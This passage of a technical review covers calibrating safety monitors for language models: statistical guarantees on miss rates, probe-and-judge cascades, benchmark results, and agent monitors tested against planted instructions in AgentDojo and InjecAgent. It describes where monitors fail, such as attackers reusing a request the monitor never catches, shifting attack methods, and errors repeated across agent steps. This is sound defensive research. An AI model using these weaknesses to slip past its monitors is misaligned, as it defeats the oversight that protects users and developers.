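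Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply both kinds of guarantee to monitors that read a language model's output as it is generated. To limit misses, they calibrate on unsafe outputs only and choose the least sensitive threshold that satisfies the condition. A miss means that the monitor raises no alarm at any point in an unsafe output, so n counts whole outputs. They knew of no earlier tool for monitoring language models that guaranteed a limit on the miss rate.

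If an engineer instead calibrates on ordinary traffic and counts a loss whenever a dangerous exchange is cleared, the guarantee limits only the miss rate multiplied by the base rate. The imaginary company could meet a 0.1% limit of this kind without running its monitor, because no more than 0.1% of its exchanges are dangerous.

The main practical difficulty is finding enough dangerous examples. With a base rate of one in 100,000, a random sample of traffic would need about 300 million exchanges to include 2,995 dangerous ones, and someone would have to recognise them all. Tong and colleagues had a similar shortage in their data on state-led mass killings, where only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded one. Their method uses half of those 60 for training, which leaves 30 for setting the threshold. Even if the threshold catches all 30, the lowest limit they can place on the miss rate with 90%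 confidence is about 7%. Instead of searching traffic for dangerous examples, AI companies can ask red teams to write them.

### Certifying a cascade

The arguments above deal with one threshold, but a cascade of a probe and a judge has two. The engineers can reduce the two to one by deciding how they will move together before looking at the calibration set. They write down a series of settings from least to most cautious, lowering both thresholds at each step. Each dangerous example's score is then the first setting at which the whole cascade flags it. Bates and colleagues define scores in the same way for their calibration of the average. The engineers choose the first setting that catches every dangerous example in the calibration set. With 2,995 such examples, they can certify with 95% confidence that the cascade misses at most 0.1% of dangerous cases. The required number of examples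 doesn't depend on how many stages the cascade has or whether the stages make the same mistakes.

Alternatively, the engineers could set each stage's threshold separately, at the lowest score that stage gives to any dangerous example. Either threshold could then be too high, so to keep total misses within 0.1% and the total chance of failure within 5%, they can give each stage half of each allowance, or 0.05% of misses and a 2.5% chance of failure. The formula then requires 7,376 examples. Both stages can use the same examples if the judge scores all of them, including any that the probe would clear. Conformal risk control has no δ to divide, so only the allowance for misses is halved, and the requirement rises from 999 examples to 1,999.

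Certifying the final decision clearly causes fewer false alarms than certifying the probe and the judge separately. The one advantage of separate certificates is that the company can replace its judge without recertifying the probe.

A third approach, tuning the probe's threshold while keeping the judge's fixed, may fail because no change to the probe's threshold will make the cascade flag a dangerous example that the judge clears. Conformal risk control assumes that the most cautious setting available keeps the loss within the limit on every example. Lowering both thresholds all the way satisfies this assumption, although the cascade would then flag everything.

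### When more caution causes more misses

All the methods so far also require a monotone loss, meaning that a more cautious setting never misses an example that a less cautious one catches. A cascade that flags an example only when every stage flags it has this property, because lowering a threshold can only add flags.

If the judge in a cascade can overrule the probe, sending a wider range of probe scores to the judge can increase the number of misses. Some dangerous exchanges that the probe would have flagged by itself now go to the judge, which may clear them. The share of cleared items that are dangerous can also rise or fall when a monitor flags more items. For example, if a monitor clears ten items, one of them dangerous, and a lower threshold flags five of the harmless ones, that share rises from 10% to 20%.

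Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that conformal risk control can fail in such cases, with an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum. Their simple repair counts an example as missed at a given setting if the system misses it at that setting or at any more cautious one. This adjusted loss never rises as the setting becomes more cautious, so the guarantee holds again. But if the original loss goes up and down a lot, the company has to use a very cautious setting.

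A more flexible solution is to run a hypothesis test on each setting. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) starts with a finite list of settings, each of which may combine several thresholds. For each setting, engineers test the hypothesis that its true risk exceeds α. They calculate a p-value, which for misses is the probability of seeing as few as the sample contains, or fewer, if the true miss rate were α. A small p-value is evidence that the setting's true risk is no higher than α.

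With 100 settings, some unsafe ones may look safe by luck. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by requiring each p-value to be at most δ/100. For a 0.1% limit at 95% confidence, that raises the minimum number of dangerous examples from 2,995 to 7,598. Fixed-sequence testing avoids the increase. The engineers put the settings in order, usually starting with the most promising, and test each at the full level δ until one fails. They certify only the settings before the first failure. An unsafe setting can be certified only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, which has probability at most δ.

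The engineers must fix the order without looking at the calibration data. A poor order does not invalidate the guarantee, but it may end the test before it reaches any useful setting. Learn then Test therefore also allows several starting points along the list, with δ divided among them. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) applies fixed-sequence testing to a cascade of a probe and an expensive expert model. When the method limits the cascade's error rate, it ranks the settings by their error on a separate set of examples and returns no policy if no setting passes. The limit applies to overall accuracy, which mixes misses with false alarms, so a company that wants to limit misses would need to run the test on dangerous examples.

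With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that Learn then Test certifies has a risk of at most α. The company can therefore choose any certified setting, such as the one with the fewest false alarms, even if it measures false alarms on the same data used for certification. The method can also limit several risks at once. For example, a company could require both a miss rate below 0.1% and a false positive rate below 0.05%. A setting would then have to pass one test on dangerous examples and another on harmless ones. The guarantee would cover both missed dangers and false alarms, but there may be no setting that passes both tests.

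*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that the average guarantee still holds, with a small penalty added to α, if removing one calibration example hardly changes the risk of the chosen setting. For a general loss, the penalty is too large to be useful here. By the paper's formula, 1,000 examples and 101 candidate settings give a penalty of about 7.5 percentage points, and reducing it to 0.1 points would take about eight million examples. The penalty can be much smaller for systems that answer only when they are confident, where the limit applies to errors among the answers they give. In that case, it depends on how far the threshold moves in the ranking when one example is removed. If the threshold moves one place on average, 1,000 examples give a penalty of about 0.2 points. A limit on the share of cleared items that are dangerous has the same form.

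The four methods compare as follows.

| Method | Guarantee when applied to misses | Examples must be | Allows for losses that go up and down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | The miss rate, averaged over possible calibration samples, is at most α | Exchangeable | No |
| Neyman-Pearson classification | With probability at least 1 − δ, the miss rate is at most α | Independent | No |
| Upper confidence bounds | With probability at least 1 − δ, the miss rate is at most α | Independent | No |
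| Learn then Test | With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified setting has a miss rate of at most α | Independent | Yes |

### What the proofs assume

All four guarantees require the calibration examples and future dangerous items to come from the same source, so they fail if attackers change their methods after the company sets its threshold. If engineers know how the mix of cases will change, they can correct for it by giving more weight to the calibration examples that will become more common. "Conformal Risk Control" by Angelopoulos and colleagues proves a guarantee for this correction, and another for examples altered within a known range. For a monitor, the second would mean counting an example as missed if the monitor clears any rewording of it from a fixed collection. Neither extension helps with an attack that nobody has anticipated.

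Independence is a stronger requirement than exchangeability, and red-team data can easily violate it. If a team writes 60 dangerous requests and produces 50 variations of each, the company has 3,000 examples but perhaps only 60 independent ones. That is enough to certify a 5% limit but far too few for 0.1%. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) derives the same minimum of 59 for a limit on false alarms, counting independent tasks rather than individual scores. Gao also notes that exchangeability alone does not support the guarantees that hold with probability 1 − δ.

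The training data can come from anywhere, as Bates and colleagues point out, because only the calibration data has to match future use. But the models must stay frozen after calibration, because retraining the probe or the judge changes the scores and voids the old threshold's guarantee. Updating the monitored model does the same if the probe reads its activations. Each new calibration brings a new chance of failure. A company that recalibrates every month on fresh examples at δ = 5% could have a 46% chance of at least one bad threshold within a year.

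The labels must also be correct. If someone labels a pancake recipe as dangerous and the engineers set the threshold at the lowest score in the sample, the monitor will flag everything that scores at least as high as the recipe. The miss rate stays low, but the monitor becomes unusable. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) finds that the standard Neyman-Pearson threshold is too cautious when labels are wrong at random, and corrects it using estimates of how often labels are wrong. It is more worrying if labellers fail to recognise the subtlest dangerous requests, because those requests never enter the calibration set and a monitor that misses all of them can still pass.

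### What the guarantees leave out

Even when every assumption holds, the limit applies only to dangerous items as a whole. If one kind of attack makes up 0.1% of them, a monitor could miss every instance of it and still stay within a 0.1% limit. Setting a separate limit for each of ten categories would take 2,995 examples per category. For all ten limits to hold at once with 95% confidence, the simplest method divides δ by ten, which requires 5,296 examples per category, or almost 53,000 in total. *HNPclassifier* (2026) is software for a related problem in which the classes are ordered by severity. It sets the thresholds in sequence and gives each class its own α and δ, so a company could set a stricter limit for weapons than for fraud.

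The limit also doesn't apply to individual requests. A monitor with a miss rate of 0.1% may always catch some dangerous requests and never catch others, and an attacker who finds one that it never catches can use it repeatedly.

Like any one-sided guarantee, this one limits only misses, so the false positive rate can be very high. A monitor that gave every exchange a random score could still pass calibration on 2,995 dangerous examples, but its threshold would be so low that it would flag about 99.97% of harmless traffic. In experiments by Schirmer and colleagues, strict limits on misses also led to high false alarm rates, though less extreme ones. Getting both rates low requires a better classifier, because a larger calibration set only lets the company set its threshold closer to the best one for its existing classifier.

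### Zero misses on a known list

None of these methods can certify a miss rate of exactly zero, because (1 − α)ⁿ equals 1 when α is zero, however large the sample is. An exact guarantee is possible only when the task is to recognise members of a known, finite list of dangerous items.

A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom invented in 1970, does this with very little memory. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, a program uses several hash functions to convert the item into positions in the row, one per function, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an item later, the program computes the same positions and reports a match if all of those bits are 1. Adding more items never changes a 1 back to 0, so every item on the list matches. An item that isn't on the list can match by accident if other items have set all its bits. When half of the bits are 1, a filter with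 ten hash functions wrongly matches about one unlisted item in 1,000.

A learned Bloom filter adds a classifier to save memory. The classifier accepts most items on the list but misses some. Because the list is finite, the builder can run the classifier on every item and store all the misses in a backup Bloom filter, which checks whatever the classifier rejects. *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching* (2019) improves the design by putting another Bloom filter in front of the classifier. This filter removes most unlisted items with little computation and never rejects a listed item, whereas a probe can.

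If the front filter wrongly passes a share f₁ of unlisted items, the classifier wrongly accepts a share p of those it receives, and the backup filter wrongly matches a share f₂ of the rest, the overall false positive rate is

f₁ × (p + (1 − p) × f₂)

With f₁ at 10%, p at 1% and f₂ at 5%, the overall false positive rate is about 0.6%. *Optimizing Learned Bloom Filters by Sandwiching* (2018) uses this relationship to decide how to divide memory between the two filters. The backup filter should get memory first, up to a certain size. Beyond that, adding memory to the front filter lowers the overall rate more, because it reduces both the classifier's false positives and the backup's.

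*Cascaded Learned Bloom Filter for Optimizing Model-Filter Size Balance and Fast Rejection* (2025) extends the design to a chain of several classifiers and filters. Its search for good settings is efficient because the best settings for the later filters depend on the earlier filters only through the product of the earlier filters' false positive rates. Viola and Jones faced a harder problem with their face detector, partly because each stage could also miss faces.

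A company could add a backup filter that lists every known dangerous request its cascade misses. The system would then catch those requests as long as their wording stayed exactly the same. If the engineers also added the misses from their calibration set, a second test on that set would show no misses, but the miss rate on new requests would be the same as before.

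## Benchmark experiments with cheap probes and expensive judges

A calibration guarantee holds for any classifier, so a company can't use it to predict how many judge calls or false alarms it will have to pay for. Researchers measure both on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of labelled examples. Most of their experiments measure how much of a judge's accuracy a cascade can keep at a fraction of the price, and few measure how often the cascade misses something.

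### A probe that sends uncertain cases to a judge

McKenzie and colleagues were the first to combine an activation probe with a language-model judge in a monitoring cascade. To train the probe, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 messages in matched pairs. In one pair, a coastal town asks how to stop a factory from dumping waste, and a teacher asks how to revive a school composting project. GPT-4o then rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and they discarded every message rated between 4 and 7. The probe reads activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, Meta's open 70-billion-parameter model.

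The test data came from six other collections, which include requests for harmful help, clinical notes and records of models using software tools. GPT-4o labelled these too. Removing ambiguous cases and balancing the two classes left 6,461 test conversations.

The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold loosens. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probe averaged 0.916 across the six collections, and Llama-3.3-70B, prompted as a judge, averaged 0.929. The probe performed about as well as mid-sized judges that needed roughly a million times as much computation.

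AUROC is a poor way to choose a first stage that must miss almost nothing. Suppose one probe gives 5% of dangerous items a lower score than any harmless item and ranks everything else perfectly. Its AUROC is 0.95, but it can't get its miss rate below 5% without escalating all the harmless traffic. Another probe gives 10% of harmless items a higher score than any dangerous item and ranks everything else perfectly. Its AUROC is 0.90, but it can catch every dangerous item while escalating 10% of the harmless ones.

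In the cascade, the judge read between 10% and 100% of the conversations, starting with those whose probe scores were closest to the median, and the final score was the average of the probe's and the judge's scores. A fine-tuned judge with 8 billion parameters reached the same AUROC by reading 40% of the conversations as by reading all of them without the probe. One judge with a billion parameters was worse than the probe, but adding its scores still improved the result, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. Another judge of that size made the result much worse. No cascade beat the 70-billion-parameter judge reading every conversation.

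McKenzie and colleagues say they would not recommend escalating the cases around the median in a deployed system, where the purpose of calling a conversation high-stakes would be to send it for further checks. They used the median because their probes were too poorly calibrated for a score of 0.5 to mark the point of greatest doubt.

The probes also had weak spots that the averages don't show. On a collection of mental-health posts, they did worse than almost every judge, and the researchers don't know why. In hand-written tests, the word "emergency" was enough to make the probe label a harmless question about a food delivery as high-stakes, and other wording made it miss requests that really were high-stakes. Further training on as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it noticeably.

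### Probes that add terms only when unsure

A cascade can also run entirely inside the probe. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start from the usual linear probe, which multiplies each activation zᵢ by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₀ + Σ wᵢzᵢ

A linear probe can't recognise a danger that shows only when two activations are high together. Adding the term Σ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ, which covers every pair of activations, fixes this, and further terms cover groups of three, four and five. The researchers train the terms one at a time and freeze each before starting the next, so the calculation can stop after any term and the sum so far still works as a classifier.

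For each prompt, the system computes the linear part and converts the score into a probability of harm. If the probability is very low or very high, it stops. Otherwise it adds the next term and checks again. This is the two-threshold rule with up to five stages, so the later terms can't catch a dangerous prompt that the linear part has cleared.

Oldfield and colleagues trained the probes on WildGuardMix, which has 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to fool a classifier. They report F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. The cascade often scored about as well as the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe. However, the full polynomial's F1 score on test prompts was only 0.04 to 1.35 points out of 100 higher than the linear probe's across four monitored models,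 although the gain was as large as 10% for some categories of harm.

The choice of test data affected scores far more than the choice of probe did. The linear and polynomial probes scored between 95 and 98 on prompts held out from the training set, but between 83 and 89 on the separate test set.

### Predicting when the judge will help

Both of these cascades escalate to the judge when the probe is unsure. Pona and colleagues object, as Trapeznikov and colleagues did to earlier cascades, that a judge is worth calling only if it is likely to improve the answer. They add that the probe may be confidently wrong, in which case these cascades would not escalate.

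They give an example of each problem, with a budget that lets the judge read 20% of the conversations. One is a radiologist's note about a wrist scan, labelled low-stakes. The probe correctly scored it 0.05, but this was close enough to the median for the uncertainty rule to escalate it, and the judge then wrongly scored it near 1. The other is a conversation about damaging someone's car, labelled high-stakes. The probe confidently scored it as low-stakes, so the uncertainty rule did not escalate it to the judge, which would have scored it correctly.

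Calibrate-Then-Delegate, their method, therefore uses a second probe to predict the "delegation value" of asking the judge:

v = P_judge(correct label) − P_probe(correct label)

For the wrist scan, the probe gave the correct label a probability of about 0.95 and the judge gave it almost zero, so v was −0.95. For the car conversation, v was about +1. Calculating v requires the correct label and the judge's score, which aren't available for a new conversation. The researchers therefore calculated it for 1,380 labelled examples and trained the second probe to predict it from the monitored model's activations. When the predicted value exceeds a threshold λ, the cascade calls the judge and uses its score instead of the first probe's. The cascade correctly called the judge for the car conversation and not for the wrist scan.

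The experiments used four of the six collections from McKenzie and colleagues, with 1,586 test examples split evenly between the two classes. The monitored model was Llama-3.2-1B, which is much smaller than the original study's model. The strong judge was Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. The weak judge was Llama-3.2-1B itself, which did worse than the probe on average.

With the strong judge and a 35% budget for judge calls, the new method beat uncertainty-based escalation by 4.0 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) and 2.8 points of accuracy. With the weak judge, the gains were 4.4 and 6.6 points. The original uncertainty method averages the probe and judge scores instead of replacing one with the other. When both methods combined the scores in the same way, the new method still did better at low and moderate budgets.

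The second probe's predictions were imprecise, with a rank correlation to the true values of 0.33 for the strong judge and 0.57 for the weak one. The probe still found conversations where the weak judge's score was better than the first probe's, even though that judge was worse on average in all four collections. It also kept the cascade from wasting money. When the budget allowed the weak judge to read 80% of the conversations, the uncertainty method used the full budget, while the new method stopped at about 35% and was more accurate.

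### Certified budgets and certified accuracy

Pona and colleagues choose the threshold λ by the fixed-sequence testing described in the previous section. They start with 100 candidates and use a separate sample to discard any that escalate more conversations than another candidate without performing better. To certify a budget, they test whether the true share of escalated conversations is below the limit, starting with the threshold that escalates least. Of the thresholds that pass, they choose the one that performed best on the separate sample. Over 500 random splits of the data with a 30% budget, the chosen threshold exceeded the budget in 3% of trials with the strong judge and 4% with the weak one, within the 10% the method allowed.

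The researchers can instead certify a minimum accuracy and make as few judge calls as possible. They tested this with the strong judge and an 80% accuracy target, and compared it with accepting any threshold that reached 80% on the calibration examples.

| | Certified threshold | Uncertified threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which accuracy fell below 80% on new examples | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Trials in which the method found an acceptable threshold | 66.0% | 99.2% |
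| Average share of conversations the judge read | 45.2% | 20.8% |

The certificate more than doubled the number of judge calls, and the method returned nothing in a third of trials. A company would need a fallback for that case, such as sending everything to the judge.

Neither certificate limits misses. The budget certificate covers only the judge's cost. An accuracy of 80% allows errors on 20% of all conversations. If half the conversations are high-stakes and every error is a miss, the cascade misses 40% of the high-stakes ones.

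The same procedure could limit misses with a different loss. Pona and colleagues define the performance risk as

R(λ) = E[L(s, Y)]

where s is the cascade's final score, Y is 1 for a dangerous conversation and 0 for a harmless one, and L is 1 for any wrong answer. To certify the miss rate, L would have to be 1 only when Y is 1 and s is below the flagging threshold t, and the average would have to run over dangerous conversations alone:

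R_miss(λ, t) = P(s < t | Y = 1)

The engineers would also have to include different values of t among the candidates, because changing λ can't catch a conversation that both the probe and the judge score below t.

The second probe probably needs retraining as well. The delegation value weights corrected false alarms and corrected misses equally. In real traffic, where almost everything is harmless, most judge calls would go to correcting false alarms.

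### Alarms while the model is still writing

Schirmer and colleagues come closer to a guarantee against misses. Their monitors apply a single threshold to an answer as a language model writes it. Most of their experiments limit the false alarm rate, the share of safe outputs that set off an alarm at any point.

In the mathematics experiments, two models solved problems step by step. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, got 90% of the answers right, and Mistral-7B, an older open model, got 26%. A wrong answer counted as unsafe, and a separate model trained to check mathematical reasoning scored each step. The researchers set limits on false alarms from 5% to 50%, and their thresholds kept false alarms within those limits.

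E-valuators, which learn how scores usually develop over the course of right and wrong answers, caught somewhat more of the wrong answers than these simple monitors but took longer to do it. The simple monitors raised their alarms about halfway through an answer on average. On Mistral's answers, one version of the e-valuator also exceeded its 5% and 10% limits.

The false-alarm limits also held on two collections of harmful content, but detection rates differed. The monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs in one collection, where the score came from a model trained for that kind of data. In the other, a set of conversations between red-teamers and a language model, the score came from Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, and detection stayed below 80% even with loose limits on false alarms.

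Schirmer and colleagues tested limits on the miss rate only for mathematics, where they calibrated on incorrect answers. The miss rate stayed within the chosen limit, but strict limits produced many false alarms, especially for Claude. The researchers connect this with Claude's larger share of safe answers, but that share can't directly raise the false alarm rate, which is measured only among safe answers. Claude's rarer mistakes may be harder to tell from correct reasoning. They also leave fewer incorrect answers for calibration, which forces a more cautious threshold.

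These results are weak evidence about rare dangers. Between 10% and 74% of the answers were wrong, so unsafe examples were easy to collect, and nobody was trying to hide a mistake from the monitor. The method could be applied unchanged to harmful conversations, but the experiments don't show how many false alarms it would cause there.

The researchers also tested whether the monitor could work without the checking model. A language model assigns a probability to each word fragment it writes, and a very low probability may indicate uncertainty. Using these probabilities as the score takes almost no extra computation. With the false-alarm limit at 30%, this score caught about half of Mistral's wrong answers, whereas the checking model caught more than 90%. As the first stage of a cascade, it would therefore keep about half of the errors from reaching a judge. The trained probes described above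 are stronger signals and also add almost no computation.

### Passing cases from weaker to stronger judges

When a probe's score is too weak, a cheap judge can replace it. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses a cascade of three judges to decide which of two answers people would prefer. Mistral-7B judges every pair first. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to GPT-3.5 and then, if necessary, to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict.

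The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration sample, the system agrees with people on at least a fraction 1 − α of the pairs it decides. Its usefulness depends on how well each judge's confidence predicts its errors. The judges tended to be overconfident, both in the probabilities they assigned to their answers and in the confidence they stated when asked. Jung and colleagues therefore prompted each judge five times, each time with a few examples of human preferences, and averaged the answers, so that confidence fell when the five runs disagreed.

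The experiments used 500 calibration examples, set δ at 10% and were repeated on 1,000 random splits. On a set of chatbot conversations, GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. The cascade met an 85% agreement target in 91% of the splits and gave a verdict on 63% of the pairs. GPT-4 supplied fewer than a fifth of those verdicts. On summaries, the cascade met a 90% target in 90.8% of the splits and gave a verdict on 56% of the pairs. The guarantee also held when the calibration answers and the test answers came from different models.

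Whether the cascade saves money depends on the baseline. With five prompts per judge, it cost about 40% less than prompting GPT-4 five times for every pair, but almost three times as much as prompting GPT-4 once. With one prompt per judge, it cost about a third less than prompting GPT-4 once per pair. In that setting it met its target in 90% of the splits and decided 61% of the pairs.

Two later papers found limits to the method. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reran the cascade with newer open judges and an 85% target. It also trained a small network to estimate each judge's confidence from its answers to different prompts. With δ at 10%, at least 90% of the runs should meet the target.

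| Data | Runs that met the target, original confidence measure | Runs that met the target, trained confidence measure |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions (AlpacaEval) | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot conversations (Chatbot Arena) | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| Summaries (TL;DR) | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpful and harmless answers (HH-RLHF) | 46.9% | 51.6% |

The results were worst on the data closest to safety monitoring. A second cascade, which started with Mistral-7B, fell short of 90% on all four datasets with either measure.

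Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to cases in which higher confidence did not mean better agreement with people. This can't be the whole explanation, since fixed-sequence testing remains valid even when the order is poor. Some runs may have failed only because of chance variation in the test examples, which the guarantee does not cover, but that seems unlikely to account for a success rate of 47%, so the cause remains unclear.

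Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, extend the approach from two answers to sets of five to 20. Their system first makes a shortlist that has a probability of at least 1 − α of containing the answer people prefer. It then picks one answer if it is confident enough, with an error rate of at most ε when the preferred answer is on the shortlist. Together, these limits guarantee agreement of at least (1 − α)(1 − ε), or 81% if both are 10%.

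The multiplication also assumes that the shortlist is no worse on the cases where the system is confident enough to answer. The shortlist's guarantee doesn't ensure this, because it applies to all cases taken together. Li and colleagues make this assumption, and their data support it.

A stronger judge is also less useful if it repeats the weaker one's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a 2026 study of cascades that run a cheap judge first, found that judges agreed with each other more closely than with the reference labels on all seven sets of graded ratings.

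A guaranteed rate of agreement does not limit misses either, because it counts misses and false alarms alike and excludes every case the system declines to decide. If a safety monitor declined as often as the chatbot cascade, people would have to read more than a third of its traffic.

### How small a miss rate the benchmarks could reveal

Supporting a 0.1% limit on misses requires at least 2,995 dangerous examples. The next table shows the lowest limit that each test's high-stakes examples could support if the monitor missed none of them.

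| Test data | High-stakes examples | Lowest limit on misses with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues, all six collections | about 3,230 | 0.09% |
| McKenzie and colleagues, largest collection | about 1,490 | 0.2% |
| McKenzie and colleagues, smallest collection | 43 | 6.7% |
| Pona and colleagues, examples used for certification | about 280 | 1.1% |

Only the pooled collections are large enough, and a limit for the pool would not hold for each collection separately. The WildGuardMix test set has 1,700 prompts, which would be too few even if all of them were harmful. For existing probes, however, the main obstacle is currently the miss rate rather than the shortage of examples. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe from McKenzie and colleagues missed 57% of high-stakes conversations. A few hundred examples are enough to establish that. Larger test sets would matter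 for a first stage with a much looser threshold.

Making half of the examples high-stakes is a sensible way to measure detection when dangerous examples are scarce. Miss rates and false positive rates don't depend on the mix, but the cost of running a cascade does. On a balanced benchmark, running the judge on 35% of the conversations can't cover all the high-stakes ones, which make up half. At the imaginary company, running it on 35% would mean 3.5 million judge calls a day to look for 100 dangerous exchanges.

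The labels make the task easier than it would be in practice. McKenzie and colleagues removed the ambiguous conversations, where a monitor is most likely to go wrong. Many of the remaining conversations are high-stakes but not dangerous, such as a patient describing a serious illness. A probe may detect these and still miss someone who is hiding a request for a weapon.

Repeating an experiment on 500 or 1,000 random splits doesn't make up for this, because every split reshuffles the same examples. It checks that a guarantee holds when calibration and test data come from the same source, which is already proven mathematically. Testing on a new source is more informative, and the six collections from McKenzie and colleagues include two that the researchers never used during development. The probes beat every judge except the largest on one of these, a multilingual set of red-team prompts, but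 did worse than almost all the judges on the other, the mental-health collection.

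## Tests of calibrated alarms on agents and unfamiliar tasks

The hardest test of a calibrated threshold is to lock it and then change the task, the tools, the attacks or the monitored model. Gao locked thresholds in four settings and then applied them to separate test cases. The thresholds were meant to cap the false alarm rate at 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, so they did not limit misses.

### Good rankings and poor alarms

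The first setting used high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues. In the second, before the model had written anything, the monitor predicted whether it would refuse a request. The table gives results for monitors that combined a probe with a text classifier.

| Setting | AUROC | Cases caught, 5% false-alarm budget | Cases caught, 10% false-alarm budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
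| Coming refusals | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |

A monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 missed more than a third of the high-stakes conversations at the stricter setting, partly because the calibration set was small. It contained only 69 low-stakes conversations, so Gao had to put the 5% threshold at the highest score among them, and the actual false alarm rate was 0.7%. The probe still helped, since the text classifier alone caught only 38% of the high-stakes conversations.

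The third setting was AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools such as email and banking, and some of the text it reads contains planted instructions. The monitor scored the agent just after it read a planted instruction and predicted whether the agent would follow it. Gao ran each case ten times and counted the ten runs as one unit.

One probe, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 5% budget it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once. Allowing for the small sample, its true detection rate was probably below 8%. Comparing the two figures slightly exaggerates the contrast, because the AUROC is for single attempts and the detection rate is for whole cases. Gao's main probe had an AUROC of 0.80 when measured by case, and it caught two of the 38.

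The thresholds set to limit false alarms to 10% failed to do so. The main probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and combining it with the text classifier increased the count to 15 (20%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The two sets evidently differed, even though the agent, tools and code were the same. A threshold calibrated to limit misses could fail in the same way.

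In the fourth setting, a probe predicted whether an agent working in a web browser would fail its task. Its AUROC was 0.87, but the calibration set contained only 23 independent harmless cases. The minimum-sample formula requires 59 for a 5% limit and 29 for a 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold and recorded the absence of alarms as an abstention rather than a false alarm rate of zero.

Gao warns against reading these results as a general verdict on probes. The four settings are not a random sample of tasks, and the first two tests are retrospective. The AgentDojo test covered one attack and one layer of one small model, and it included 38 dangerous cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance.

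AUROC can also mislead developers while they train a monitor. When Gao trained the refusal monitor to rank well only at low false-alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. At the 5% budget, the same approach reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

### Steps and tasks

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and a monitor that checks each one has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless step sets off an alarm with probability p, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n steps is

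1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the alarms are independent and p is 5%, the share of tasks that set off at least one alarm is 23% for five steps, 40% for ten and 64% for 20. Without independence, the share for ten steps could be anywhere from 5%, if the same tasks set off every alarm, to 50%, if no task sets off more than one.

Repeated checks reduce misses, because a dangerous task goes undetected only if every check misses it. If each check misses with probability m and the errors are independent, all n checks miss with probability mⁿ. A monitor that misses half of all dangerous steps would then miss about one in 1,000 tasks with ten dangerous steps.

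| Errors across ten steps | Harmless tasks with a false alarm (5% per step) | Dangerous tasks missed (50% per step) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 0.1% |
| The same on every step | 5% | 50% |

The miss rate calculated by assuming independent errors is far too low if some tasks are hard to recognise at every step. Suppose the monitor misses every step of one dangerous task in ten, and 44% of the steps in the others. It still misses about half of all dangerous steps, but it misses 10% of dangerous tasks instead of 0.1%. Errors are likely to repeat across steps when the same probe reads the same disguised request ten times. An alarm at a later step also helps little if the first step has already done the harm.

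The safest solution is to calibrate on whole tasks, scoring each by its most suspicious step. The guarantee then holds regardless of how the errors within a task are related. What counts as a task must also be the same in calibration and in use. When Gao counted only one of the ten attempts at each AgentDojo case and recalibrated, the combined monitor's detection rate at the 10% budget ranged from zero to 96%, depending on the attempt used.

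### Separate limits for each part of a tool call

An agent's whole tool call can also be too large a unit for one threshold. A call to send an email, for example, has fields for the recipient, the subject and the body. Text from a web page may properly influence the body, but it should never determine the recipient. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) therefore calibrates a separate threshold for each role a field can play, such as target (where the action goes), credential or content.

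If a single limit α covers all fields, a role that makes up a share p of those fields can have a rate of harmful values as high as α/p. Targets made up about 12% of the fields in the data, so a 1% overall limit would allow about 8% of targets to be harmful. On InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions, a system with a 10% overall limit let through every attacked target field and still met that limit, because only 2.9% of all fields were harmful.

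These rates count harmless fields in the denominator, so they would be low wherever attacks were rare. In the experiments, attackers tampered with 85 to 94% of the target fields, so the results are close to miss rates. For ordinary traffic, Rahman and colleagues describe a version that calibrates only on attacked fields.

Their monitor compares each field with the untrusted text the agent has read and with the user's request. A field is suspicious if it resembles the untrusted text much more closely than the request. The researchers calibrated thresholds for a 2% limit on harmful targets, then kept them fixed while changing the conditions.

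The role-specific thresholds stayed within the limit in all eight tests with new attacks or new models. In another experiment, the researchers calibrated on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tools and tested on the fourth, using six models. The thresholds stayed within the limit in all 24 combinations, with a worst rate of 1.5%. Simpler methods stayed within it in 12 to 19 of the 24.

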